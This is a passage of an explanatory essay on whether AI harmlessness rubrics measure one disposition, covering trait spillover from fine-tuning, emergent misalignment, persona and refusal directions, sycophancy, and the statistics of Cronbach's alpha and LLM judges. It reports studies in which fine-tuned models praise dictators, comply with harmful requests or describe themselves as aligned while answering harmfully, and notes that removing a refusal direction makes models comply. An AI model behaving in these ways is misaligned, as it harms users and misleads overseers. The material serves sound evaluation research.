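Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how trying to increase each of 24 traits affected the others. The traits included power-seeking, sycophancy, cooperation, caring about animals and compliance with harmful requests. They tried to increase each trait in four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning (further training to reproduce 50 example answers), and reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that an LLM judge scored highly on the trait. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before assistant training) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method suited every model. The same judge then scored each altered model on all 24 traits.

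Spillover was common but fairly small. In the median run, the average change in the other traits was 0.27 times the change in the target trait, and the ratio was similar for every method. A single latent variable would produce much larger ratios. Under the rank-one condition, the ratio of spillover to direct effect is λⱼ/λᵢ for i→j and λᵢ/λⱼ for j→i. The absolute values of these two ratios multiply to 1, so their average is at least 1. The comparison is rough because the reported figure is a median of averages, but the other traits changed less than the target did in 234 of the 237 runs.

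This shows that training did not change these traits through a single variable alone. But Hunter and colleagues didn't choose the traits to measure a single value, and there is little reason to expect one disposition to cause both an interest in aesthetics and a desire for power. A fair test of harmlessness would need the same table for behaviors proposed as indicators of it.

They also tested whether spillover is symmetric, by predicting the effect of A on B from the effect of B on A. The rank correlation between predicted and actual spillover was 0.18 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.56 after reinforcement learning. Neither correlation tests for rank one, because a matrix of effects can have rank one without being symmetric. For example, if A and B have loadings of 0.9 and 0.3 and each training run raises the latent variable by 1, training A raises B by 0.3 and training B raises A by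 0.9. The product of these two spillovers still equals the product of the direct effects, as rank one requires.

Individual pairs of traits are more informative. After supervised fine-tuning, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standardized units, while training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. If a single latent variable caused both traits, the direct effects of training on the two targeted traits would have to have the same product as these cross-effects, about 0.05. That would make each direct effect about 0.22 if they were equal, barely above the 0.2 that Hunter and colleagues required to count a run as successful.

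A correlation between cooperation and compliance may explain the greater symmetry after reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to this kind of training. In a simulation, a trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it was correlated with something that did. If an AI model's cooperative answers also tend to be the compliant ones, rewarding either trait will increase the other. The correlation is the same in both cases, at least at the start of training, so the spillovers should be similar. This requires only that the two traits appear in the same answers, for whatever reason.

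Hunter and colleagues then ran a separate factor analysis for each AI model, covering 19 of the traits, with 73 to 89 altered versions of the model as the rows. Three factors explained about half the variance and were very similar in all three AI models. One combines narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and sycophancy. Another contrasts caring and agreeableness with punitiveness and spite, and the third combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Differences between developers can't explain these factors, because each analysis used versions of only one AI model. The number of factors is less certain, since the supervised fine-tuning runs alone supported only one or two. Self-preservation's strongest loading on any factor was close to zero, much like its loading on Petrova and Burden's general component.

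The most striking spillover for a harmlessness rubric came from supervised fine-tuning on cooperative answers, which raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each. The psychological literature would predict the opposite in people. A developer who trained for cooperation as one more sign of a good disposition would have made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, such as one from a poisoner.

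However, some of that effect probably came from fine-tuning in general. When the training targeted other traits in Qwen3.5-9B, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 0.56 and caring about the user fell by 0.99. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. In this model, the drift was strongly toward the base version, as if fine-tuning on almost anything undid some of the earlier training. Across all three models, drift predicted spillover from supervised fine-tuning (rank correlation 0.58) much better than symmetry did.

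Drift can also produce a false rank-one result. If every training run caused the same drift and no other spillover, the rows would be identical apart from the direct effects, and the spillovers would pass the test even though no disposition connected the traits. Evaluators can correct for this by training another copy on neutral data and subtracting its changes before testing. Hunter and colleagues trained such copies. In Qwen3.5-9B, the copies' changes were about half as large as typical spillover.

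Spillover may also come from the training data. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that example answers written to show one trait also contain hints of others. In an earlier experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers from other AI models, without targeting any trait. The Llama model's traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.90.

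### Emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence for a shared cause is emergent misalignment, in which training an AI model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. Because the code was nearly identical, the difference seems to lie in what it implied about its writer's intentions.

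A single narrow dataset supplies only one row of the spillover table, and one row always has rank one, so testing for a common cause requires comparing the patterns of change across several datasets. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight AI models on each of 13 datasets. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and giving dangerous advice. They left out test prompts on the same subject as the training data, so that bad medical advice, for example, would not count as a spillover from training on bad medical advice.

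The usual single score is the share of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. It had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change across the behaviors, but left 40.5% of the variance in the individual changes unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned AI models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. The largest difference was usually in deception. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work in which insecure code led to control-seeking and privacy violations, while incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

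The 40.5% does not directly measure departure from rank one, because it pools eight AI models that could have different loadings, and eight questions are a noisy measure of any general tendency. A better summary would leave less unexplained. The results look like the effects of a strong shared cause and more specific causes.

That shared cause doesn't seem to be the caution factor. Averaged over the datasets, no AI model's overall refusal rate changed by more than 6.3 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B refused slightly more often after fine-tuning, even though its misbehavior increased by an average of 0.217 on the same scale. However, many of the test prompts gave no reason to refuse, so this evidence is indirect.

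### A persona as the latent variable

Several researchers think the shared cause is a persona, a character the AI model can adopt. Nadaf looked for one inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) came from the description of the speaker. The differences involved much the same few dimensions for four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine. Nadaf calls these dimensions a persona subspace.

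Nadaf then changed the subspace directly. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona to the original AI model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

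These experiments come close to changing η itself and observing the effect on the indicators. They are better evidence for a common cause than any correlation between scores, but all the results come from one AI model. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other causes may contribute.

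In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two AI models on answers written in an "evil" character and compared them with versions trained on incorrect advice. The evil character led to far more misalignment than the incorrect advice did, with almost no loss of general knowledge, so the models weren't simply getting worse at answering. Sycophantic and hallucinating characters also carried over to new subjects. Su and colleagues conclude that character is a latent variable controlling behavior, though not the only one. Because they trained three different characters, the results fit several latent variables at least as well as a single scale from good to bad.

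Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found more direct evidence of variety. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of four AI models into thousands of features that people can often interpret, then strengthened selected features one at a time. About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features led to different kinds of bad answer to the same question: demands to be worshipped, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization. A feature that could cause misalignment could not always be used to remove it, so the same score can have different causes in different fine-tuned versions of a model.

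If one persona controlled everything an AI model does, it should also affect how the model describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fit it better. Versions trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, security or legal data always chose the aligned one, but when given ten attempts at each test question, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

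These results do not fit rank one, in which a single variable causes both behavior and self-description. Training on legal data and on financial advice had similar effects on harmful behavior, so the effects on self-description should have been similar too, but they were not. This argument is complicated by the possibility that a malicious character might also lie about itself. But a preliminary analysis of the activations found that harmful behavior and self-assessment corresponded to nearly unrelated directions in every version, which suggests at least two variables.

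### Ordinary generalization from the data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve a persona. They argue that AI models generalize most to prompts that resemble their training data. Using each model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which reduces noise and usually strengthens a correlation.

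The two accounts predict different spillover tables. With one latent variable, training on different datasets should affect test prompts in the same proportions, since S(i→j) depends on the test prompt only through its loading. If similarity matters, the prompts most affected should change with the dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found support for both accounts. Activations before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in how safely AI models later answered individual questions. But different datasets didn't produce the same pattern across questions, as they would have if the original AI model alone had determined it.

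Li and colleagues also tested whether a supposedly general direction for misalignment transfers between datasets. In an Olmo model, the directions after training on medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but the medical direction was unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28%, which would not be expected if both directions reflected a single cause.

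Format explains part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. This weakens one piece of evidence for a common persona, Nadaf's finding that three independently fine-tuned AI models had changed in nearly the same direction. The models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice. These datasets all use the same advice-seeking format, and they also led to the same kind of self-description in Weckauff and colleagues' study. The similarity may therefore come partly from the format.

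But distance alone can't explain why the same insecure code had such different effects when Betley and colleagues labeled it as course material, or how Nadaf could cause misalignment without any training data. The best reading of both results is that AI models contain broad tendencies that training can strengthen, and that the data determine which ones it strengthens and on which prompts they appear.

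### Refusal and sycophancy inside AI models

The most relevant evidence for the three refusal items comes from experiments on refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) traces this work to Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 identified a single direction in the activations of AI models that controls refusal. Removing it makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse. The direction looks like a common cause of all three refusals, much like the caution factor.

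*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later extracted 11 directions for different categories of refusal. All of them made the AI models refuse, and they differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as a bare refusal or a claim not to understand. However, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that in Gemma-2-9B-IT, removing features linked to one category's direction mainly reduced refusals in that category. If the same is true of refusals about weapons and fraud, a developer could weaken one kind without weakening the other much, and the two would share only part of their cause.

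How researchers find a refusal direction also affects what it means. The method in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), which follows Arditi and colleagues, subtracts a model's average activations on 450 harmless prompts from those on 450 harmful ones. The resulting direction could reflect recognition of harm, a decision to refuse, or both. Other studies measure recognition and refusal separately. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, though the paper's account of how harm leads to refusal held for just two of four models. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm detection was nearly unrelated to the later change that produces a refusal, with cosines no larger than 0.10.

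So a refusal may depend on at least two variables: how harmful the request seems to the AI model, and how readily the model refuses. Better recognition of harm would help the model both refuse the poisoner and answer the parent. Greater readiness to refuse would improve its score on the poisoner's request but worsen its score on the parent's. Either change could raise the score on a rubric with only dangerous requests, so that score can't be used to distinguish them.

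Sycophancy raises a similar problem for helpfulness. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed a Gemma 2 model in 948 situations to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the text identified the kind of sycophancy 57.8% of the time, while simple classifiers given the model's activations were always right from the 14th layer onward.

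The perfect separation is not very surprising, because the AI model had read different instructions in each condition and its activations would almost certainly have differed anyway. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test with situations that created the pressure without those instructions, and still got 96.7% accuracy. But different situations also produce different activations, even if the model comes to agree in the same way in each. Removing the directions specific to each kind of agreement changed the model's output by less than 7%, and all three kinds shared a dominant direction. The study is good evidence that similar answers can accompany different internal states, but weaker evidence that those states cause the answers.

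### From broad misbehavior to ordinary differences

Together, these experiments support the existence of several latent variables, each affecting a range of behaviors. Two plausible candidates are readiness to refuse and a tendency to act as a reckless or malicious character. Neither matches harmlessness as the five-item rubric defines it. Greater readiness to refuse would worsen the score on the health question, and no experiment here shows that raising refusals also improves the protection of private data.

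A cause of broad misbehavior may also explain little of the ordinary variation in harmlessness among AI models. A large dose of alcohol impairs memory, balance and reaction time together, but it doesn't explain why some sober people have better memories than others. Suppose that raising a malicious persona by one unit lowers every safety score by 10 points. If released AI models differ on this persona with a standard deviation of only 0.1, it contributes a standard deviation of 1 point to each score. If separate influences on each score contribute a standard deviation of 5 points, two scores will correlate across these models at only 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04, even though changing the persona in the laboratory would strongly affect both.

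There is some reason to think the real situation is similar. Nadaf's AI model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions before fine-tuning, and the versions that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data gave almost none. AI models that all score near zero on measures of a malicious persona can still differ in whether they tell a worried parent how much of a painkiller is too much.

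Readiness to refuse is more likely to explain ordinary differences, because it resembles refusal strictness, the first factor that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found in the benchmark results of 134 AI models. But strictness across models and a refusal direction inside one model could be different things. To connect them, researchers would have to measure the internal variable in many models and check whether it predicts how often each model refuses both dangerous and harmless requests.

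A developer could test the five-item rubric more directly by training six copies of one AI model, five on a different item each and the sixth on neutral data. After subtracting the neutral copy's changes, the developer could compare the 20 spillovers onto untrained items with the rank-one prediction. If training on privacy improved only privacy, the rubric could still be a sound composite, but its total would not measure a single disposition in that model.

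## What internal consistency shows and does not show

Checking internal consistency, the degree to which the items in a set correlate, is cheaper than training six copies of an AI model because it requires only a table of scores. Researchers usually summarize internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that the psychologist Lee Cronbach presented in 1951. By convention, a value above 0.70 is acceptable.

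In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 44 language models possible replies to everyday questions and asked how similar each reply was to the model's own thoughts. Each of ten human values, such as tradition and power, had its own set of items. The alphas, which measure internal consistency, ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, and Han and colleagues concluded that the benchmark consistently measures the intended values. They may be right, but alphas of this size are also compatible with very weak correlations between items, or with items that measure several unrelated dispositions.

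### How alpha is calculated

Alpha compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate items:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ_T²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i, and σ_T² is the variance of the total. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they correlate positively, AI models that score high on one item tend to score high on others, so the total varies more and alpha rises toward 1. For items scored 0 or 1, σᵢ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of AI models that pass the item. Alpha is then called KR-20, after Kuder and Richardson, who published it in 1937.

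If every item has the same variance, the formula simplifies to standardized alpha:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where r̄ is the mean correlation between pairs of items. *The Relationship Between Unstandardized and Standardized Alpha, True Reliability* notes that popular software prints both versions, which can tempt researchers to report the larger one. The two can differ considerably for a safety rubric. An item that nearly every AI model passes has little variance, so it hardly affects the first version, but it counts as much as any other item in the second.

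Standardized alpha rises with the number of items, even when their mean correlation stays the same. With a mean correlation of 0.2, alpha is 0.33 for 2 items, 0.71 for 10 and 0.90 for 37. Petrova and Burden reported an alpha of 0.978 for 37 behaviors with a mean correlation of 0.54, and took it to show that the behaviors reliably measure a common construct. They would still have obtained 0.90 if the mean correlation had been only 0.2.

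Tests of school and university subjects show the same effect in practice. *The Cronbach’s Alpha of Domain-Specific Knowledge Tests Before and After Learning* pooled results from 55 samples and found a typical alpha of 0.85, although the mean correlation between items was 0.22. Alpha was high because the tests were long. By the standardized formula, about 20 items with that mean correlation produce an alpha of 0.85. If one of the values in *Value Portrait* had 50 items, an alpha of 0.76 would require a mean correlation of only 0.06.

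### High alphas without a common factor

A mean correlation can also hide the pattern of the correlations. Suppose a rubric has 20 prompts about dangerous requests and 20 about private data. Prompts on the same subject correlate at 0.5, and prompts on different subjects don't correlate at all. The mean correlation over all pairs is 0.24, and alpha is 0.93, even though the rubric measures two unrelated dispositions. A test of the tetrad condition would detect this, because the products of correlations within subjects are 0.25 and the products across subjects are zero.

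Alpha can stay high even when the behaviors measure several unrelated dimensions. If 36 behaviors fell into six unrelated groups of six, with correlations of 0.9 inside each group, alpha would be 0.84. Petrova and Burden's data don't look like this, since almost all their behaviors correlated positively. But their alpha does little to rule out unrelated groups, and their principal component analysis is better evidence on that point.

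*Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats an example that Jose Cortina published in psychology in 1993. A questionnaire covers three independent dimensions, and items on the same dimension correlate at a modest 0.30. Alpha rises from 0.28 with six items to 0.64 with 18, even though the dimensions are still independent. The review treats an alpha above 0.90 as suspicious, because test writers can reach it by asking nearly the same question many times. A rubric writer could do the same with ten slightly different requests for the same poison.

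Alpha can also be low when a single factor fully explains the correlations among items. For example, four items that depend on one factor and correlate at 0.2 have an alpha of only 0.50. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* therefore recommends factor analysis for finding out how many dimensions a test has.

### A rubric reduced to refusals

The mean correlation in the five-item harmlessness rubric is low because the health question correlates negatively with the refusals, which offsets much of the positive correlation among them.

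| Items included | Mean correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All five items | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| All except the health question | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Three refusals only | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Statistical software often lists what alpha would be if each item were deleted. For the full rubric, deleting the health question gives 0.73, deleting privacy gives 0.41, and deleting any one of the refusals gives −0.15. An evaluator who follows these numbers will remove the health question first and privacy next. The remaining rubric has an excellent alpha, but it gives full marks to an AI model that refuses every request.

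Software also tends to warn about items that correlate negatively with the rest and suggest reversing their scores. Reversing makes sense for a questionnaire that mixes "I am often sad" with "I am usually cheerful". Reversing the health question would raise alpha from 0.33 to 0.76, but it would also give a point to AI models that refuse to tell a parent how much painkiller is too much for a child.

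Alpha can be negative, and the value of −0.15 is not an arithmetic error. In *Starting at the beginning* (2003), an introduction to alpha, the psychologist David Streiner lists four myths about the coefficient: that it must lie between 0 and 1, that it is a fixed property of a scale, that it measures only internal consistency, and that higher is always better.

### What alpha means under each model

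Under a reflective model, alpha has a clear interpretation. Suppose every item has a variance of 1 and the same loading λ on the latent variable η, and the errors are independent. The total score is kλη plus the sum of the errors. The latent variable contributes k²λ² to the variance of the total, and the errors contribute k(1 − λ²). The share that comes from the latent variable is therefore

k²λ² / (k²λ² + k(1 − λ²)) = kλ² / (1 + (k − 1)λ²)

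Since λ² is the correlation between any two items, this is standardized alpha. It equals the reliability of the total, which is the share of the total's variance that isn't error.

When the loadings differ, alpha is lower than the reliability, and some critics want to abandon alpha for that reason. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend it as a lower bound, since an underestimate can still show that a test is reliable enough.

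A low alpha is a warning if an evaluator claims that one disposition causes all the scores. Fifty prompts about private data with a mean correlation of 0.1 would have an alpha of 0.85. If the evaluator got an alpha of 0.30 instead, the mean correlation would be below 0.01. The judge might be too erratic, or some prompts might be confusing. Protecting medical records and protecting passwords might also have little to do with each other, in which case they shouldn't share a subscale.

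Under a formative model, alpha is not evidence for or against a rubric. Suppose evaluators could record the five harmlessness behaviors without error. They would get the same totals every time they repeated the evaluation, so the reliability would be 1, but alpha would still be 0.33. Alpha is still a lower bound on reliability, as Sijtsma and Pfadt say, but here it is too far below the true value to be useful.

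The mismatch arises because alpha treats differences between items as error. Cortina (1993) explains that researchers have to choose a reliability estimate based on the kind of error that concerns them, and that alpha is for error from using different items. This error matters to an examiner who draws 40 questions from a pool of a thousand, because a student might have done better with another 40. But participants who ask an AI system to refuse to help poisoners and to protect medical records want those two protections in particular, not a random sample from a pool of possible harms, so a model's score on another pair cannot replace its score on these.

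Streiner (2003), in *Being Inconsistent About Consistency*, calls the two kinds of instrument scales and indexes. A *scale*, such as an anxiety inventory, consists of signs of an underlying construct and should be internally consistent. Streiner does not require this of an *index*, such as a measure of quality of life, whose items define the construct. In these terms, the fifty privacy prompts form a scale, while the whole harmlessness rubric is an index. An evaluator with a two-level rubric should therefore report an alpha for each subscale but not for the composite.

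Stadler, Sailer and Fischer apply the distinction to school subjects in *Knowledge as a formative construct* (2021). Knowledge of biology might consist of knowledge of ecology, evolution, genetics, morphology and physiology. Teaching a student genetics improves their knowledge of biology, but not necessarily of ecology. If a test of all five had a high alpha, the score might mostly reflect intelligence or diligence. Some researchers have argued that the international school assessment PISA is largely an intelligence test, because one factor explains so much of the variance in its scores. Similarly, an AI's safety score might mostly reflect its general capability.

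Stadler and colleagues go further and write that a high alpha on such a test would show that it isn't working as intended, which seems too strong. Hard-working students may learn all five parts of biology, just as a developer with a large safety budget may train an AI model in all five harmlessness behaviors. A formative model allows any correlations, so neither a high alpha nor a low one is a fault.

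Edelsbrunner, Simonsmeier and Schneider (2025) continued the debate about knowledge tests in *The Reliability, But Not the Cronbach’s Alpha, of Knowledge Tests Matters*, a reply to Zitzmann and Orona. The distinction between reliability and alpha is important for rubrics because a careless judge also lowers alpha. If half the variance of each of the five scores were random noise, the mean correlation would fall from 0.09 to 0.045 and alpha from 0.33 to 0.19. Someone who dismisses a low alpha because the construct is formative still has to show by other means that the scores are accurate.

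### Scores from a language model

When an LLM judge scores the items, alpha or KR-20 may not show how accurate the judge is. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this with 210 short answers to science questions. Zhu assembled each answer from a checklist of ten statements and so knew which statements it contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each statement was present in each answer. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong, nearly always because it accepted a statement that was missing. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

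The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing statements, yet KR-20 was almost the same on its verdicts (0.522) as on the correct ones (0.523).

Zhu attributes the close match partly to coincidence. Independent errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the items correlate more and brought the coefficient back up. An evaluator can't detect this from KR-20 alone, because some errors raise it and others lower it.

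The set of answers affects KR-20 much more. In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in completeness. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer was equally likely to include a given statement, and 0.68 when some answers included few statements and others nearly all of them. In another comparison, KR-20 was 0.46 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set of answers, and 0.45 for a judge with a 10% error rate on a less varied set.

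The same thing can happen when the rows of the table are AI models. If developers all train their next models to about the same standard, those models will differ less and KR-20 will probably fall, even though the rubric and the judge are unchanged. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) interprets a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to act as a judge. Zhu makes a related criticism of this interpretation. The coefficient also depends on how much the judged samples differ in quality, so a capable judge could fail on a set of very similar samples.

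Zhu's data also show the problem with treating items as a random sample. One statistic that does this, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, estimates how often a pass or fail matches the decision that a much longer checklist would give. At a pass mark of five statements, the estimated accuracy of the correct verdicts was only 0.78, although their accuracy is 1 for someone who cares only about those ten statements.

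### How a halo effect raises alpha

A halo effect adds to the correlations between items and so raises alpha. If a judge's overall impression makes the scores for unrelated behaviors correlate at 0.3, alpha will be 0.68 with five behaviors and 0.90 with 20.

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured halo in a preregistered audit. In the main part, 12 LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays separately on five qualities, such as grammar and argument. With the effects of overall essay quality and each judge's strictness removed, the five scores still had a mean correlation of 0.15 to 0.49, depending on the judge. If the scores had nothing else in common, correlations of that size would produce alphas from 0.47 to 0.83.

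The planned comparison suggested that LLM judges show more halo than trained people, but the people had scored different essays on different qualities. A comparison on the same essays, added to the plan later, found no such excess, and the audit leaves the question open. One reason for caution is that estimates of halo depend heavily on the method. The same human raters' correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the audit analyzed them alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it analyzed them with the LLM judges.

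The audit also tested asking the judge for each of the five scores in a separate call, as a remedy for halo. This reduced halo in five of the six judges tested, and the median correlation between scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16. If every pair of scores correlated at the median, alpha would fall from 0.69 to 0.49, so someone who chose the procedure with the higher alpha would choose the one with more halo.

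### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Another common check is whether several judges give the same scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) used five LLM judges from three companies to find the parts of a rubric that caused the most disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, then rewrote those parts more clearly without seeing any human ratings.

On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which concerns agreement between raters, not correlation between items. Rewriting other parts in the same way had little effect, so finding the disputed parts helped. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (estimated difference −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither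 kind of agreement changed reliably.

Han and Kim suggest that an editor who resolves an ambiguity may choose a different meaning from the one people had in mind. For example, two judges might disagree about whether an AI model leaks private data when it reminds a patient of their own doctor's name. An editor could settle this by rewriting the item to treat every name as a leak. The judges would then agree, but AI models would lose points for something few participants in a consultation would object to.

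Judges can also make the same mistake for no obvious reason. In a preliminary test, Han and Kim used a criterion that required a response to ask the user no follow-up questions. Two judges passed a response made up entirely of follow-up questions. One of them correctly explained that the response failed, then recorded a pass.

Han and Kim's results come from one rewriting procedure and a panel in which three of the five judges were Claude models, so clearer rubrics might still bring judges closer to people in other settings. But the results do show that judges can agree more with each other without any sign that they agree more with people. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous items, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those items should mean. For a publicly endorsed value, the participants are the natural people to ask.

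### What to report for a composite

For a composite, the evaluator should first report coverage, since no analysis of the scores can reveal a behavior that nobody scored. This can be a table with every concern that participants endorsed in one column and the items that address it in the other. If participants also asked that an AI model never encourage self-harm, the five-item rubric would leave the cell beside that concern empty. Stadler and colleagues complain that researchers usually try to maximize correlations between items when they should try to cover the full breadth of the construct.

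The evaluator should also compare the judge with people on each item, because errors on different items can cancel out in the total. A judge that is too lenient about privacy and too strict about the health question may still get the total right. Petrova and Burden's judge agreed well with people on overall scores, but much less on which criteria a response had met. Agreement on criteria, measured by F1, was 0.69 for desired behaviors and 0.11 for problematic ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the judge and people never selected the same criterion.

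A single agreement percentage can be misleading even for one checklist item. If 2% of responses leak private data, a judge that passes every response will be right 98% of the time. Zhu recommends reporting, for each item, how often the judge wrongly accepts a response and, separately, how often it wrongly rejects one. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could have removed many of the errors by rewriting those 5 items.

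Stability across repeated runs is closer to what people usually want from a reliability coefficient, but what it shows depends on what changes between runs. Running the same judge twice with the same prompt measures only the randomness in its output. In a small pilot, Zhu's judge returned identical scores both times, but a bad judge could do the same. Choi and colleagues vary the judge's prompt by adding typing errors and line breaks or replacing words with synonyms, then check whether the scores stay consistent. An evaluator should also collect new responses from the AI models under test, since these vary too.

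Software updates also make scores unstable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000. An evaluator who changed judges like this could wrongly conclude that AI models had become much less harmless since last year. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays usually detected four of the five version changes in the audit. Stable scores can still be wrong. Every judge reached a reliability of 0.80 with at most two calls per essay, but on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge differed more from the human scores than two trained people differed from each other.

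Collinearity, the degree to which other items can predict an item, shows where a composite counts nearly the same thing more than once. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

Stadler and colleagues cite a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 3.3 as the level above which researchers should act. That corresponds to an R², the share of an item's variance that the other items explain, of about 0.70. In the five-item rubric, the VIF is 3.5 for each refusal item, 1.4 for the health question and 1 for privacy. A search for a high alpha would keep the items that this check identifies as redundant. Stadler and colleagues warn against deleting items because of a high VIF alone, since deletion can change what the construct means. A high VIF can also make weights estimated by regression unstable, but it doesn't destabilize weights that a consultation fixes in advance.

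Finally, an evaluator can compare the total with an outside criterion. The invented data include two such criteria, an expert panel's ratings of harmlessness and how rarely users complain. The numbers already given determine how each criterion correlates with the unweighted totals.

| Items included | Alpha | Correlation with expert rating | Correlation with few complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five items | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
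| All except the health question | 0.73 | 0.76 | −0.17 |
| Three refusals only | 0.92 | 0.73 | −0.32 |

Reducing the rubric to refusals nearly triples alpha, but it also slightly weakens the rubric's relation to expert ratings and turns its negligible relation to complaints into a clearly unfavorable one.

Neither criterion is harmlessness itself. A low correlation with complaints wouldn't make the rubric wrong if participants care about things that users rarely complain about. A better criterion for a publicly endorsed value would be the participants' own judgment. The evaluator could show them the behavior of two AI models, without the scores, and ask which model better respects what they endorsed. If they often preferred the model with the lower total score, the rubric would probably have missed something they cared about or given it the wrong weight.

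## Setting the weights of rubric items

Whether a weight is wrong depends on the measurement model. In a reflective model, the right weights are those that best estimate the latent variable, so evidence can show which weights are right. In a composite, the weights partly define what the total means, so someone has to choose them, or choose an outcome from which to estimate them.

### Where weights come from

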